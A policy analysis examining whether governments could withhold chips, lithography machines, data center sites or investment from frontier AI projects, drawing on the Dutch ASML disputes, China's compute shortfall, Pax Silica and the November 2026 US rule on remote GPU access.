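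Washington made concessions twice. In the summer it lifted restrictions on selling chip-design software to China. In October China announced much wider controls, covering even foreign products with traces of its rare earths, and Trump threatened a further 100% tariff. Within three weeks the two governments agreed to a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies and halved one of its tariffs. Some of the US concessions only reversed measures Washington had taken during the dispute, and China also made concessions each time. Still, they are the best recent evidence that a supplier can change US policy by refusing to supply.

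The four questions explain most of the difference between Tokyo's result and Beijing's. China supplied almost everything, no other country could replace it within a year or two, and the exports were worth only a few billion dollars a year, a small share of its economy. China also made its refusal conditional. Unlike all the governments outside the United States that control a stage of the AI chip supply chain, China does not depend on American troops or weapons for its defence.

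### The Dutch refusal and the fight over older machines

The Dutch government is the only one in Europe that has refused chip technology to a major power for years. In 2018 it licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. American officials pressed the Dutch to stop the sale, and the government let the licence lapse in mid-2019. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Since 2023 the Netherlands has also limited exports of some DUV machines.

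In April 2026, members of both American parties introduced the MATCH Act, a bill that would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their machines. According to *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026), the bill would ban all exports to China of immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind of DUV, which the Dutch now restrict only in part.

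ASML had sales of €32.7 billion in 2025, 33% of which came from China. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full ban on servicing machines in China would cut revenue by 14% to 15%, or more than €4.5 billion a year, according to *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), from the news site IO+. An earlier IO+ article, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), put the total sales at risk at up to $9 billion. According to a Dutch MP's question published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, ASML expected China's share to fall to about 20% in 2026 anyway.

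Refusing to service machines it has already sold gives a supplier more leverage than refusing to sell new ones. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a sales ban would take a long time to hurt them. IO+ reports that without ASML's engineers and spare parts, the share of working chips produced by Chinese fabs would fall within 12 to 18 months.

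The Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's reach into other countries "unacceptable between partners". The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop it. If the bill passes, the government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report cited in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). The Dutch parliament also wrote to the US Congress in early December, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

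The Netherlands holds the most important chokepoint in the chip industry, but it is still vulnerable when other countries withhold parts. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order taking control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers ran short of simple chips that cost a few cents each. The Dutch government suspended the order in November.

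### How far China has replaced what it was denied

China still had no EUV machine in commercial use seven years after the Dutch refusal. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, China will have taken about eleven years to develop a replacement.

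The Chinese chipmaker SMIC also makes chips without EUV by exposing the same layer several times with DUV machines. This is slower and ruins more chips, but it produces processors only a few generations behind the best. Huawei's Ascend AI chips come from this process.

These chips can handle every stage of training a large model. Huawei pretrained openPangu-2.0-Pro, a model with 505 billion parameters, entirely on its Ascend 910B chips, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). Pretraining is the longest and most demanding stage of making a model. A team led by Huawei also did the later training of a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters on at least 1,000 of the newer 910C chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameter models* describes such training as the work Chinese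 companies have found hardest to move off Nvidia's hardware.

Running finished models is easier. The South China Morning Post reported that Huawei adapted its entire line of Ascend systems to DeepSeek's V4 within hours of the model's release. TechNode reported in December 2026 that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

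China's problem is how few of these chips it can make. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory makers expand. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying these ratios puts Huawei's output, measured in computing power, at about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and about 1% in 2028. Huawei is falling behind in the chips themselves, where it is stuck with the DUV process, even as it catches up in memory. *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, estimates that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output.

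One example of the gap is Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and will have as much as 141,000 by early 2028. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), also from Epoch AI, puts the site at about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

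Chinese developers still prefer Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. They have had access to Western chips through smuggling, licensed sales and rentals in overseas data centers, so China's progress doesn't show how its AI industry would have coped with a complete refusal. CFR warned that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would get more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

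The Dutch and American refusals have therefore kept China short of computing power but have not stopped its frontier AI projects. They have brought no known concession from Beijing, though they were hardly designed to. Neither government offered to sell EUV machines in return for a change in Chinese policy, so China had nothing to gain by bargaining and good reason to spend heavily on developing its own equipment. Dassen and the Dutch government both expect a ban on DUV machines to speed up that development.

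### Whether a supplier could refuse the United States

Anyone trying to refuse American projects would have to deal with the foreign direct product rule. Export rules normally cover goods that leave a country's own territory, but under this rule the United States also claims control over goods made abroad if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment, as almost every advanced chip factory does. In 2020 Washington extended the rule to chips made for Huawei, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September, although Taiwan had imposed no ban of its own. A related rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of American parts.

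ASML is exposed to both rules. Its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, makes the light source for its EUV machines. When the United States widened its rule on chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had their own controls. The MATCH Act could remove that exemption.

These rules let Washington block a sale, but no American export rule could make ASML deliver a machine to Intel. Washington could withhold Cymer's light sources, which would soon leave ASML unable to finish an EUV machine for anyone. That would deprive American chipmakers of machines too, so the threat would work better for deterring a Dutch refusal than for getting around one. Germany is in a similar position, because only Zeiss makes the mirrors for EUV machines and only Trumpf makes the laser.

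The Dutch government would also have trouble targeting frontier AI projects, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't buy lithography machines. If the Netherlands banned exports to the United States, the ban would hit Intel, Micron and the American fabs of TSMC and Samsung, while TSMC's fabs in Taiwan went on making Nvidia's chips. To reach a frontier AI project, the Netherlands would have to sell machines to TSMC on condition that it didn't make chips for that project. That condition would work like the American rule that the Dutch foreign ministry calls unacceptable.

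Taiwan could target frontier AI projects more precisely, because TSMC knows which chips it makes for each customer. In September 2025 the Taiwanese government announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over its representative office there, and suspended them two days later when South Africa agreed to talk. Taiwan would have far more to lose in a dispute with the United States, which sells it most of its weapons and is the only country that might come to its defence against a Chinese invasion. Many Taiwanese also see the chip industry as a reason for Americans to defend the island, and refusing to supply chips would weaken that reason.

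South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops, who help defend it against the North. Washington also has commercial leverage, because Samsung and SK Hynix need American permission to import equipment for their large memory fabs in China. Since 2026 they have had to renew that permission every year. Both countries fit Brian Blankenship's finding about military bases, that hosts which want American protection seldom refuse.

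The Netherlands is further from danger, and its protest against the MATCH Act suggests that it can oppose Washington when enough money is at stake. But it is defending its right to sell. To refuse sales, a Dutch government would have to be willing to give up revenue as well as American goodwill, and no Dutch party in government has proposed that for AI.

The suppliers' leverage is also shrinking as more chips are made in the United States. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, where it already makes processors for Nvidia, although it has been sending them back to Taiwan to be joined to their memory. It expects about 30% of its most advanced capacity to be in Arizona eventually, and the United States would still have that share if Taiwan refused to supply anything. Samsung is building a fab in Texas, SK Hynix plans to package HBM in Indiana from about 2028, and Micron is building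 memory fabs in Idaho. Under the Defense Production Act, the president could also put American orders first at any plant in the country. Those fabs would still need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and ASML's engineers, so they weaken Taiwan's leverage much more than the Netherlands' or Japan's.

### Pax Silica

Most of the governments that could refuse chips to American AI projects now belong to a supply group that the United States leads. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched the group, Pax Silica, in December 2025. By August 2026, 25 parties had signed its declaration, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, an American technology policy institute. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister signed in Washington in June,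 on the same visit during which he lobbied against the MATCH Act. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature two days later.

Taiwan attended the June Pax Silica summit without signing, according to TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026) ("Taiwan attends Pax Silica summit; US State Department calls Taiwan a key player in the AI revolution"). China is not a member of the group, which exists largely to reduce dependence on China.

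The *Pax Silica Declaration* that they signed does not require them to sell anything. For AI technology, its signatories "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", and they favour cooperating to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". A member that withheld chips from an American company would go against the spirit of the promise on access, but it would break no binding rule.

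In November ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which went a little further. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists them as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that they agreed on shared definitions of what needs protection and set up five working groups, but accepted no trade bans or treaty-like obligations. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* reported that the American official who launched Pax Silica expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

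Governments would need a group of chip suppliers to coordinate a joint refusal, and Pax Silica is the closest thing to one. But it is led by the United States, whose companies the members would be refusing, and its working groups are meant to keep technology from outsiders. The suppliers could discuss a joint refusal of American projects only in another forum.

Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Panama, all parties to the nuclear ban treaty, joined Pax Silica at its 2026 summit. Their governments refuse to assist with nuclear weapons but evidently view AI supply chains differently.

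### How long existing chips would last

A refused project would keep the chips it already had. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia processors, it recorded about 200 failures of processors or their memory in 54 days, an annual rate of roughly 8%. Technicians can return some failed chips to service, so the share lost permanently is probably lower. The table assumes that 8% fail permanently each year and that the project had planned to double its capacity annually.

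| Years after the refusal | Chips still working | Share of planned capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 46% |
| 2 | 85% | 21% |
| 3 | 78% | 10% |
| 5 | 66% | 2% |

The project could therefore run for five years with two-thirds of its chips, but it would be far behind its plans by the second year. It could still improve its models, because researchers keep finding ways to train with less compute. How much the refusal hurts depends largely on who else it covers. If only one company lost its supply, it would fall behind its rivals and might offer a great deal to get it back. If every American project stopped growing at once, none would fall behind another, but they would all lose ground to projects in China, which makes its own chips. American officials would probably treat such a refusal as a threat to national security.

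How soon a government's refusal affects a project depends on which stage of the supply chain it targets. Withholding finished chips would take effect once existing stocks ran out. A fab cut off from new supplies of photoresist would run short within months. If ASML stopped servicing machines at TSMC, the effect expected in China suggests that output would decline within 12 to 18 months, perhaps sooner because EUV machines are more delicate than DUV ones. If ASML only stopped delivering new machines, the shortage would appear at least two years later, because a new machine takes that long to order, install and bring into full use.

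### What refusal would cost the supplier

TSMC had sales of about $122 billion in 2025, around three-quarters of them to customers in North America. Losing all of those customers would cost it about $92 billion a year in sales, equal to roughly a tenth of Taiwan's GDP. Because they include Apple and others with no part in training frontier models, the cost would be much smaller if Taiwan refused only the chips meant for named frontier projects, though the US government would decide how long the refusal stayed that narrow.

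The sum is smaller for the Netherlands. Two-thirds of ASML's sales in 2025, about €22 billion, came from outside China, mostly from fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. If ASML stopped serving all its customers outside China for 18 months, it would lose roughly €33 billion. It would probably also lose most of its Chinese business if Washington withheld the light sources for its machines. No rival could take the lost orders, so ASML could recover many of them once the refusal ended, an advantage the Japanese companies that sold hydrogen fluoride did not have. However, every large customer would then start paying for an alternative to ASML.

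The loss of protection is harder to estimate. New Zealand lost its American security guarantee for refusing a few port visits, and a country that stopped the growth of America's most valuable companies could expect worse. New Zealand could manage without the guarantee because no country was threatening to invade it, but Taiwan and South Korea do face such threats.

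## Refusing land and electricity for AI data centers

Hosting data centers gives a country less leverage than chipmaking. Only a few countries control an essential step in making chips, but most have some land and electricity, and many compete to host data centers, so a company that one country turns away can usually build in another. Governments and voters have refused many data centers, nearly always because of electricity, water or land. The most serious threat to a frontier AI project's use of foreign sites came from the United States, which moved in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries.

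### Where the largest data centers stand

Epoch AI tracks large AI data centers with satellite images and building permits. Its latest data cover 99 sites, whose computing equipment can draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt would supply a city the size of San Diego. The five largest sites are all in the United States.

| Site | Owner | Power | Computing power, in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
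| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1.25 GW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1.04 GW | 818,000 |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 0.82 GW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 0.68 GW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 0.64 GW | 769,000 |

A site at Nusajaya in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, ranked fifth in a slightly earlier version of Epoch AI's data, at 0.47 GW, and was then the largest outside the United States.

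These sites are a sample. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%, and most of the sites are American. A broader count by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, found that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters as of May 2025. The American lead is smaller for data centers of all kinds. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) projects that the United States will have 56 GW at the end of 2026, about half the world total, and China more than 24 GW. The rest of Asia and the Pacific would have about 15 GW, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa about 14 GW together.

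Ownership is just as concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If a government refuses one of these companies, the company therefore still has dozens of other sites.

No leading American AI company publishes the share of its compute that is abroad, and these companies' rental agreements are often secret. OpenAI's share seems to be small. The company disclosed that it had about 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, roughly triple the year before, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. The site in Abilene, Texas, alone now has more than 1 million H100 equivalents. If OpenAI tripled its capacity again in 2026, it would have nearly 6 GW at the end of the year, and the first 0.2 GW planned for it in the United Arab Emirates would be about 3% of that.

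Chinese companies depend far more on other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American research group, estimates that they rent about 23% of China's computing power abroad in 2026 and could rent 32% in 2027. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero cites these estimates in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026). She adds that two-thirds of the computing power rented abroad comes from South-east Asia, which would be about 15% of China's total.

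### Why companies build abroad

Companies go abroad mainly because they can't get electricity quickly enough at home. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* modelled the returns on data centers in different countries and found that the time needed to get a site powered and running mattered most, ahead of the energy prices and tax breaks that governments tend to advertise. A year's delay is expensive because the company earns nothing from its chips while newer ones make them less valuable.

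The United States is still one of the fastest places to get power, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). But in some parts of the country a grid connection takes years, and local opposition is growing. Some developers build their own gas power plants beside the data center to avoid the wait. Countries that offer a quick connection and a simple permit can attract companies that would otherwise build at home.

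Gulf governments also offer money, through state funds that invest in AI infrastructure. Other countries attract data centers because of their customers. A data center that answers users' questions responds faster when it is near them, while one that trains models can be almost anywhere. Google or Microsoft might therefore want a site in India for its Indian customers even if electricity were cheaper in Texas. This gives India some leverage over services for those customers but little over training, which a government worried about more capable models would most want to restrain.

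Few countries could host the largest projects. Epoch AI (2025) calculated that 30 GW of data centers would use about 5% of the average load on the American grid and 2.5% of the load on China's. A smaller country would have to give up much of its electricity supply or build much more. If frontier AI projects grow to that size, developers will have fewer countries to choose from, but the United States and China are the best able to host them.

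### What the foreign hosts obtained

The largest foreign projects are mostly plans. The table gives their announced sizes. The figures for the first four come from company and government announcements in 2025.

| Site | Power | Stage | What the host obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates | 5 GW, including 1 GW for OpenAI | First 0.2 GW due in 2026 | Access to American chips, in return for financing equally large data centers in the United States |
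| Several sites, Saudi Arabia | About 6 GW by 2034, including 0.5 GW for Elon Musk's xAI | Early | American chips, under security and reporting conditions |
| Visakhapatnam, India | About 1 GW for Google | Planned for 2026 to 2030 | A promised investment of $15 billion |
| Narvik, Norway | 0.23 GW, with 0.29 GW possible later | Construction announced in 2025 | Company promises to share spare capacity and waste heat |
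| Nusajaya, Malaysia | 0.47 GW | Running | Investment and electricity sales |

In most of these deals the host offered concessions to get the data center. The Emirates agreed to finance American sites at least as large as their own. The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where Visakhapatnam lies, offered Google help with land, water and electricity. India's government proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centers. Saudi Arabia drafted a law that would allow a foreign country's law to apply inside some data centers on Saudi soil. A host that agreed to such terms would give up part of its power to refuse later.

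Norway's project shows how easily a host country can end up with a different tenant. The builders, the British company Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker, announced the site in July 2025 with OpenAI as its first customer. Two months later, Microsoft agreed to rent capacity there for about $6.2 billion. A Norwegian government that objected to one AI company would have to write its objection into the permit, because the builders can sign up new customers after the site is announced.

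Announced power figures also overstate what exists. Malaysia's investment minister said in November 2026 that the country's 117 data centers had a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 GW (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). That is more than Everlyn and colleagues count in all of Asia and the Pacific outside China, so most of it must be electricity that operators have reserved for future use, and some may never be needed. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators reserve large amounts early to fix the price, even though they pay a penalty if they don't use it.

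The Gulf projects became riskier in 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East and interrupted their power. In August, Brookings still described the Emirati and Saudi projects as conditional. The risk of attack may discourage foreign companies more than any host government's policy would, and it weakens a Gulf state's bargaining position with them.

### Refusals over bills, water and land

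Singapore quietly stopped approving new data centers in 2019. Data centers were using about 7% of the country's electricity, and Singapore has little land for more power stations. The pause lasted until January 2022. The government then approved a small number of efficient projects, starting with about 80 megawatts shared among four operators in 2023.

Much of the construction moved to Johor, which is connected to Singapore by a causeway about a kilometre long. Johor had around 10 megawatts of data center capacity in 2021. By 2024 it had about 1,300 megawatts, counting sites planned or under construction, according to the market research firm DC Byte. The Nusajaya campus alone now has 473 megawatts running. Singapore's own capacity also grew, to about 1,400 megawatts by 2024, because the pause exempted existing data centers and projects that already had approval.

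Singapore therefore achieved its aim of protecting its own grid, and the companies lost little because Johor offered cheaper land and electricity within reach of the same customers. Those lower prices would probably have drawn them there without the pause, but more slowly. A government trying to restrain AI would count the pause as a failure, because the region ended up with far more computing power than before.

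In Ireland, data centers used 14% of metered electricity in 2021, and the grid operator stopped accepting new ones around Dublin, a halt it expected to last until 2028. Existing sites kept growing within their contracts, and by 2024 data centers used 22% of the country's metered electricity. In August 2024 the local council refused Google permission for another data center in Dublin, citing the lack of grid capacity. The energy regulator began to allow new connections again in December 2025, but large data centers must now provide generation or storage to match their demand, and must eventually meet 80% of their annual use from new renewable power in Ireland.

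Under these terms, companies are no longer refused a data center in Dublin if they help to pay for the electricity system. That may be the best outcome for Irish households, but a government that objected to the AI itself could not accept it.

In February 2022 the Dutch government halted permits for data centers that covered more than ten hectares and drew at least 70 megawatts. It later made the ban permanent everywhere except in two northern areas where Google and Microsoft already had large sites. The halt followed a long fight over Meta's plan for a 166-hectare complex on farmland at Zeewolde. The Dutch Senate asked the government not to sell Meta the state-owned part of the land, and Meta dropped the plan in July 2022. Meta has kept building elsewhere, and its Prometheus site in Ohio now has several times the power it wanted at Zeewolde.

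Americans have also become harder to persuade. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction and sided against the data centers in nearly every one, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Some counties have already stopped approving data centers, and Brookings reports that bills for statewide bans have bipartisan support in some states.

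None of these refusals was about whether advanced AI is dangerous. That limits how far they can spread, because a company can answer a complaint about water by changing its cooling system or moving somewhere with more water, and a complaint about bills by paying for its own power plant. But the refusals do show that ordinary planning and energy law can stop a very rich company. A government that wanted to refuse for other reasons would not need new legal powers, though courts might object if it cited a water shortage when it had plenty of water.

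Local refusals in the United States could also help foreign hosts. A company turned away by one of the country's thousands of counties can try another, but if whole states refuse data centers, more of the construction will go abroad. A foreign host that now competes with Texas for a data center might then be able to set terms. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's data, more than any other state, so a ban there would matter much more than a ban in any of the towns that voted in November.

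### Refusing a new site and closing a running one

All the refusals so far concerned new sites or expansions, which harms both sides least. The company loses some planning costs and a few months, and the government gives up income it was not yet receiving. Closing a running data center would do far more damage. Epoch AI estimates that a site with 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $38 billion. Around $26 billion of that goes on servers and networking, which the owner could ship out if the host allowed it. The other $12 billion goes on buildings, land and utility works, which the owner could not move.

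The lost output would cost even more. In late November, renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $7.19 an hour, and a 1 GW site could hold roughly 410,000 of them:

410,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $7.19 ≈ $26 billion a year

Large customers pay less than this, so the true figure is lower, but it is still far more than the host earns. Allowing for cooling and normal idle time, the same site would use about 8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, the host's power companies would receive about $480 million. Taxes and jobs would add to that, but a data center employs few people once it is built, and the host could sell the electricity to someone else. On these figures, the company using the data center has much more to lose than the host.

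The host's leverage again depends on its share of the company's capacity and how long that capacity takes to replace. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. If the Emirates closed a site with 3% of OpenAI's capacity and the company took two years to replace it, OpenAI would lose about three weeks of output. A company that doubles its capacity every year would add that much capacity elsewhere in little more than two weeks. If the full 1 GW were running and OpenAI had 6 GW in total, it would lose about four months of output, which is enough to make a company bargain.

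Brookings warns that host states "may acquire structural leverage" over the United States if enough AI infrastructure moves abroad, because relocating it would be so expensive. Google's charity funds the Brookings project, and Google builds data centers in many countries, but the warning hardly serves Google's interest. Brookings also thinks AI infrastructure is unlikely ever to become as concentrated as chipmaking is in Taiwan. The warning is mainly about the future, since no foreign country now seems to host enough of any American company's compute to delay the company's work for long.

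A data center is much easier to replace than most weapons bases. Replacing the warhead depot at Coulport would have taken Britain ten to fifteen years, partly because so few places were safe enough. An AI company needs a large plot with power and a fast data connection, which many countries have. It can also copy its models to another site over the network within hours or days, so a host can't gain leverage by withholding them if the company has kept a copy elsewhere.

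In the meantime, though, the company loses computing capacity that it uses every hour. If every other data center is full, as they often are, a training run has to wait or push other work aside. The American bombs in the Netherlands, by contrast, would be just as usable after a flight to another base. A host that shuts out a data center could therefore do more harm in the first weeks than one that shuts out a bomb, but less after two years.

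A host state that closed a data center it had invited would probably face claims for compensation and make other investors wary. If it seized the site and kept the chips, Washington could stop it from getting replacements. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the American government can restrict access to chips whenever AI becomes strategically important enough. The essay is about companies that might want to move their headquarters, but the same controls would apply to a state that seized a data center.

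### Chinese companies and the rule of November 2026

Hosted compute matters most to Chinese companies, because they can't legally import the best American chips and China makes too few of its own. They could, however, legally rent chips in Malaysia or Indonesia, which engineers in Beijing used over the internet. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-east Asian data centers. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, arranged a $2.5 billion chip deal in Malaysia, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*.

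Washington had left this route open for years. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests this may have been deliberate, since rentals let American officials see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American technology and preserved "leverage for future U.S. action". Letting the dependence grow would fit Hirschman's account of trade as a source of power. The simpler explanation is that chip sellers and cloud companies lobbied for the business.

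In August 2026 an American agency began to survey Chinese companies' rentals of Nvidia chips after the Beijing company Moonshot released a strong model, Kimi K3, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. In early November Nvidia began requiring its partners abroad to keep at least 51% of their rental business non-Chinese, according to Downing (2026) in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

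The Commerce Department's rule took effect on 19 November. It has two main parts, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The first requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The second requires a licence for almost all exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. US-based companies are exempt from the second part if the exporter files reports.

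"Significant" means more than 12 million units on a scale that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Colossus 2 has the computing power of almost 2,000 times that many. Operators can't get under the limit by splitting a customer's work among several small sites, because the rule adds together data centers that are networked to work as one.

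The rule also applies to data centers that are already running. One that was serving Chinese companies above the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The United States can cut off the operator's next shipment of chips, even though it doesn't control the land or the power supply in Johor. That threat is enough to make most operators comply, because a data center that can't buy new chips soon loses its customers.

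If Malaysia alone had turned Chinese tenants away, they could have gone to Thailand or Indonesia. Moonshot reportedly looked as far as Europe, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. A refusal by the owner of the chips applies in all these places, because under the rule a data center in Finland needs a licence for a large Chinese customer just as one in Johor does. Without a licence, the customer can only find a host willing to break the rule, use smuggled chips, or go back to the limited supply of Chinese chips.

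Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months, but that gap could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release needs a fixed amount of computing, a doubled gap roughly implies that Moonshot gets at least half of its computing power abroad, more than twice the Chinese average. The forecast comes from unnamed people when Chinese companies have reason to complain about the rule. It also assumes a complete loss, while the rule allows licences.

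Another Chinese company, Z.AI, is already late with a model of about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. The rule hasn't caused the delay so far. One source blamed it partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. But the source expected the new limits on computing to push the release into early 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a smaller model that it describes as matching models three or four times its size. A shortage of computing power can therefore also push companies to use it more efficiently.

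### Who did the refusing

Malaysia did not ask for the rule and has a lot to lose from it. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion). Garcia Herrero estimates that more than 45% of data center capacity in Malaysia and in Thailand is linked to China, through the owner or the tenant. Her central estimate for the four South-east Asian countries named in the rule is 32%, but this is quite uncertain because the figure would be 63% if every tenant she couldn't identify were Chinese.

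The Malaysian government cooperated anyway. On 24 November the United States blacklisted the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related firms, which it suspects of diverting chips. Malaysia told its data center operators not to host any of the seven, lease them space or provide them with services, and said it would not let itself be used to evade export controls (CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). It had good reason to agree. According to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), American companies are its largest foreign investors, and the US rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licensing.

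A great power made this refusal, and the hosts carried it out. For a small state, that is almost the opposite of the nuclear ban treaty, in which states without the weapons decide for themselves what to withhold. Malaysia's land and electricity were valuable to Chinese companies only because the data centers there ran on American chips, so whoever controlled the chips could decide who used the data centers.

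American companies may end up with the capacity that Chinese ones lose. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes the head of a firm that tracks rental prices as saying that Asian operators are "trying to broker it into the US". B300 rental prices fell by about 7% between the end of October and 24 November. Such a small fall suggests operators expect to find other tenants, though the fall came within days of the rule and prices may drop further. Mustaffa's source, the former project manager, thought up to half of the future capacity already signed for in South-east Asia might never appear.

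A host government that wanted to slow all frontier AI projects would therefore have to leave its data center space empty, which Malaysia has not tried. It would lose both American and Chinese tenants, and their money would probably go to a neighbour. The four South-east Asian countries would have more effect together, since they provide most of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. But they compete with one another for data centers, and after the rule they all need American permission to fill the ones they have.

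## Refusing investment in frontier AI companies

A government without a chip factory or room for a data center may still own part of an AI company. State funds in the Gulf and Singapore have put billions of dollars into Anthropic and its rivals, and Norway's fund owns large stakes in the companies that build most of the data centers. But money from any investor buys the same chips, so a fund that refuses to invest has leverage only when other investors are scarce.

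### Who pays for frontier AI

Most of the money comes from the earnings of large technology companies. Early in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta told investors they planned roughly $500 billion of capital spending that year, mostly on data centers and their equipment. Their businesses had brought in about $420 billion in cash in 2025, so they would probably have to borrow some of the $500 billion. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026).

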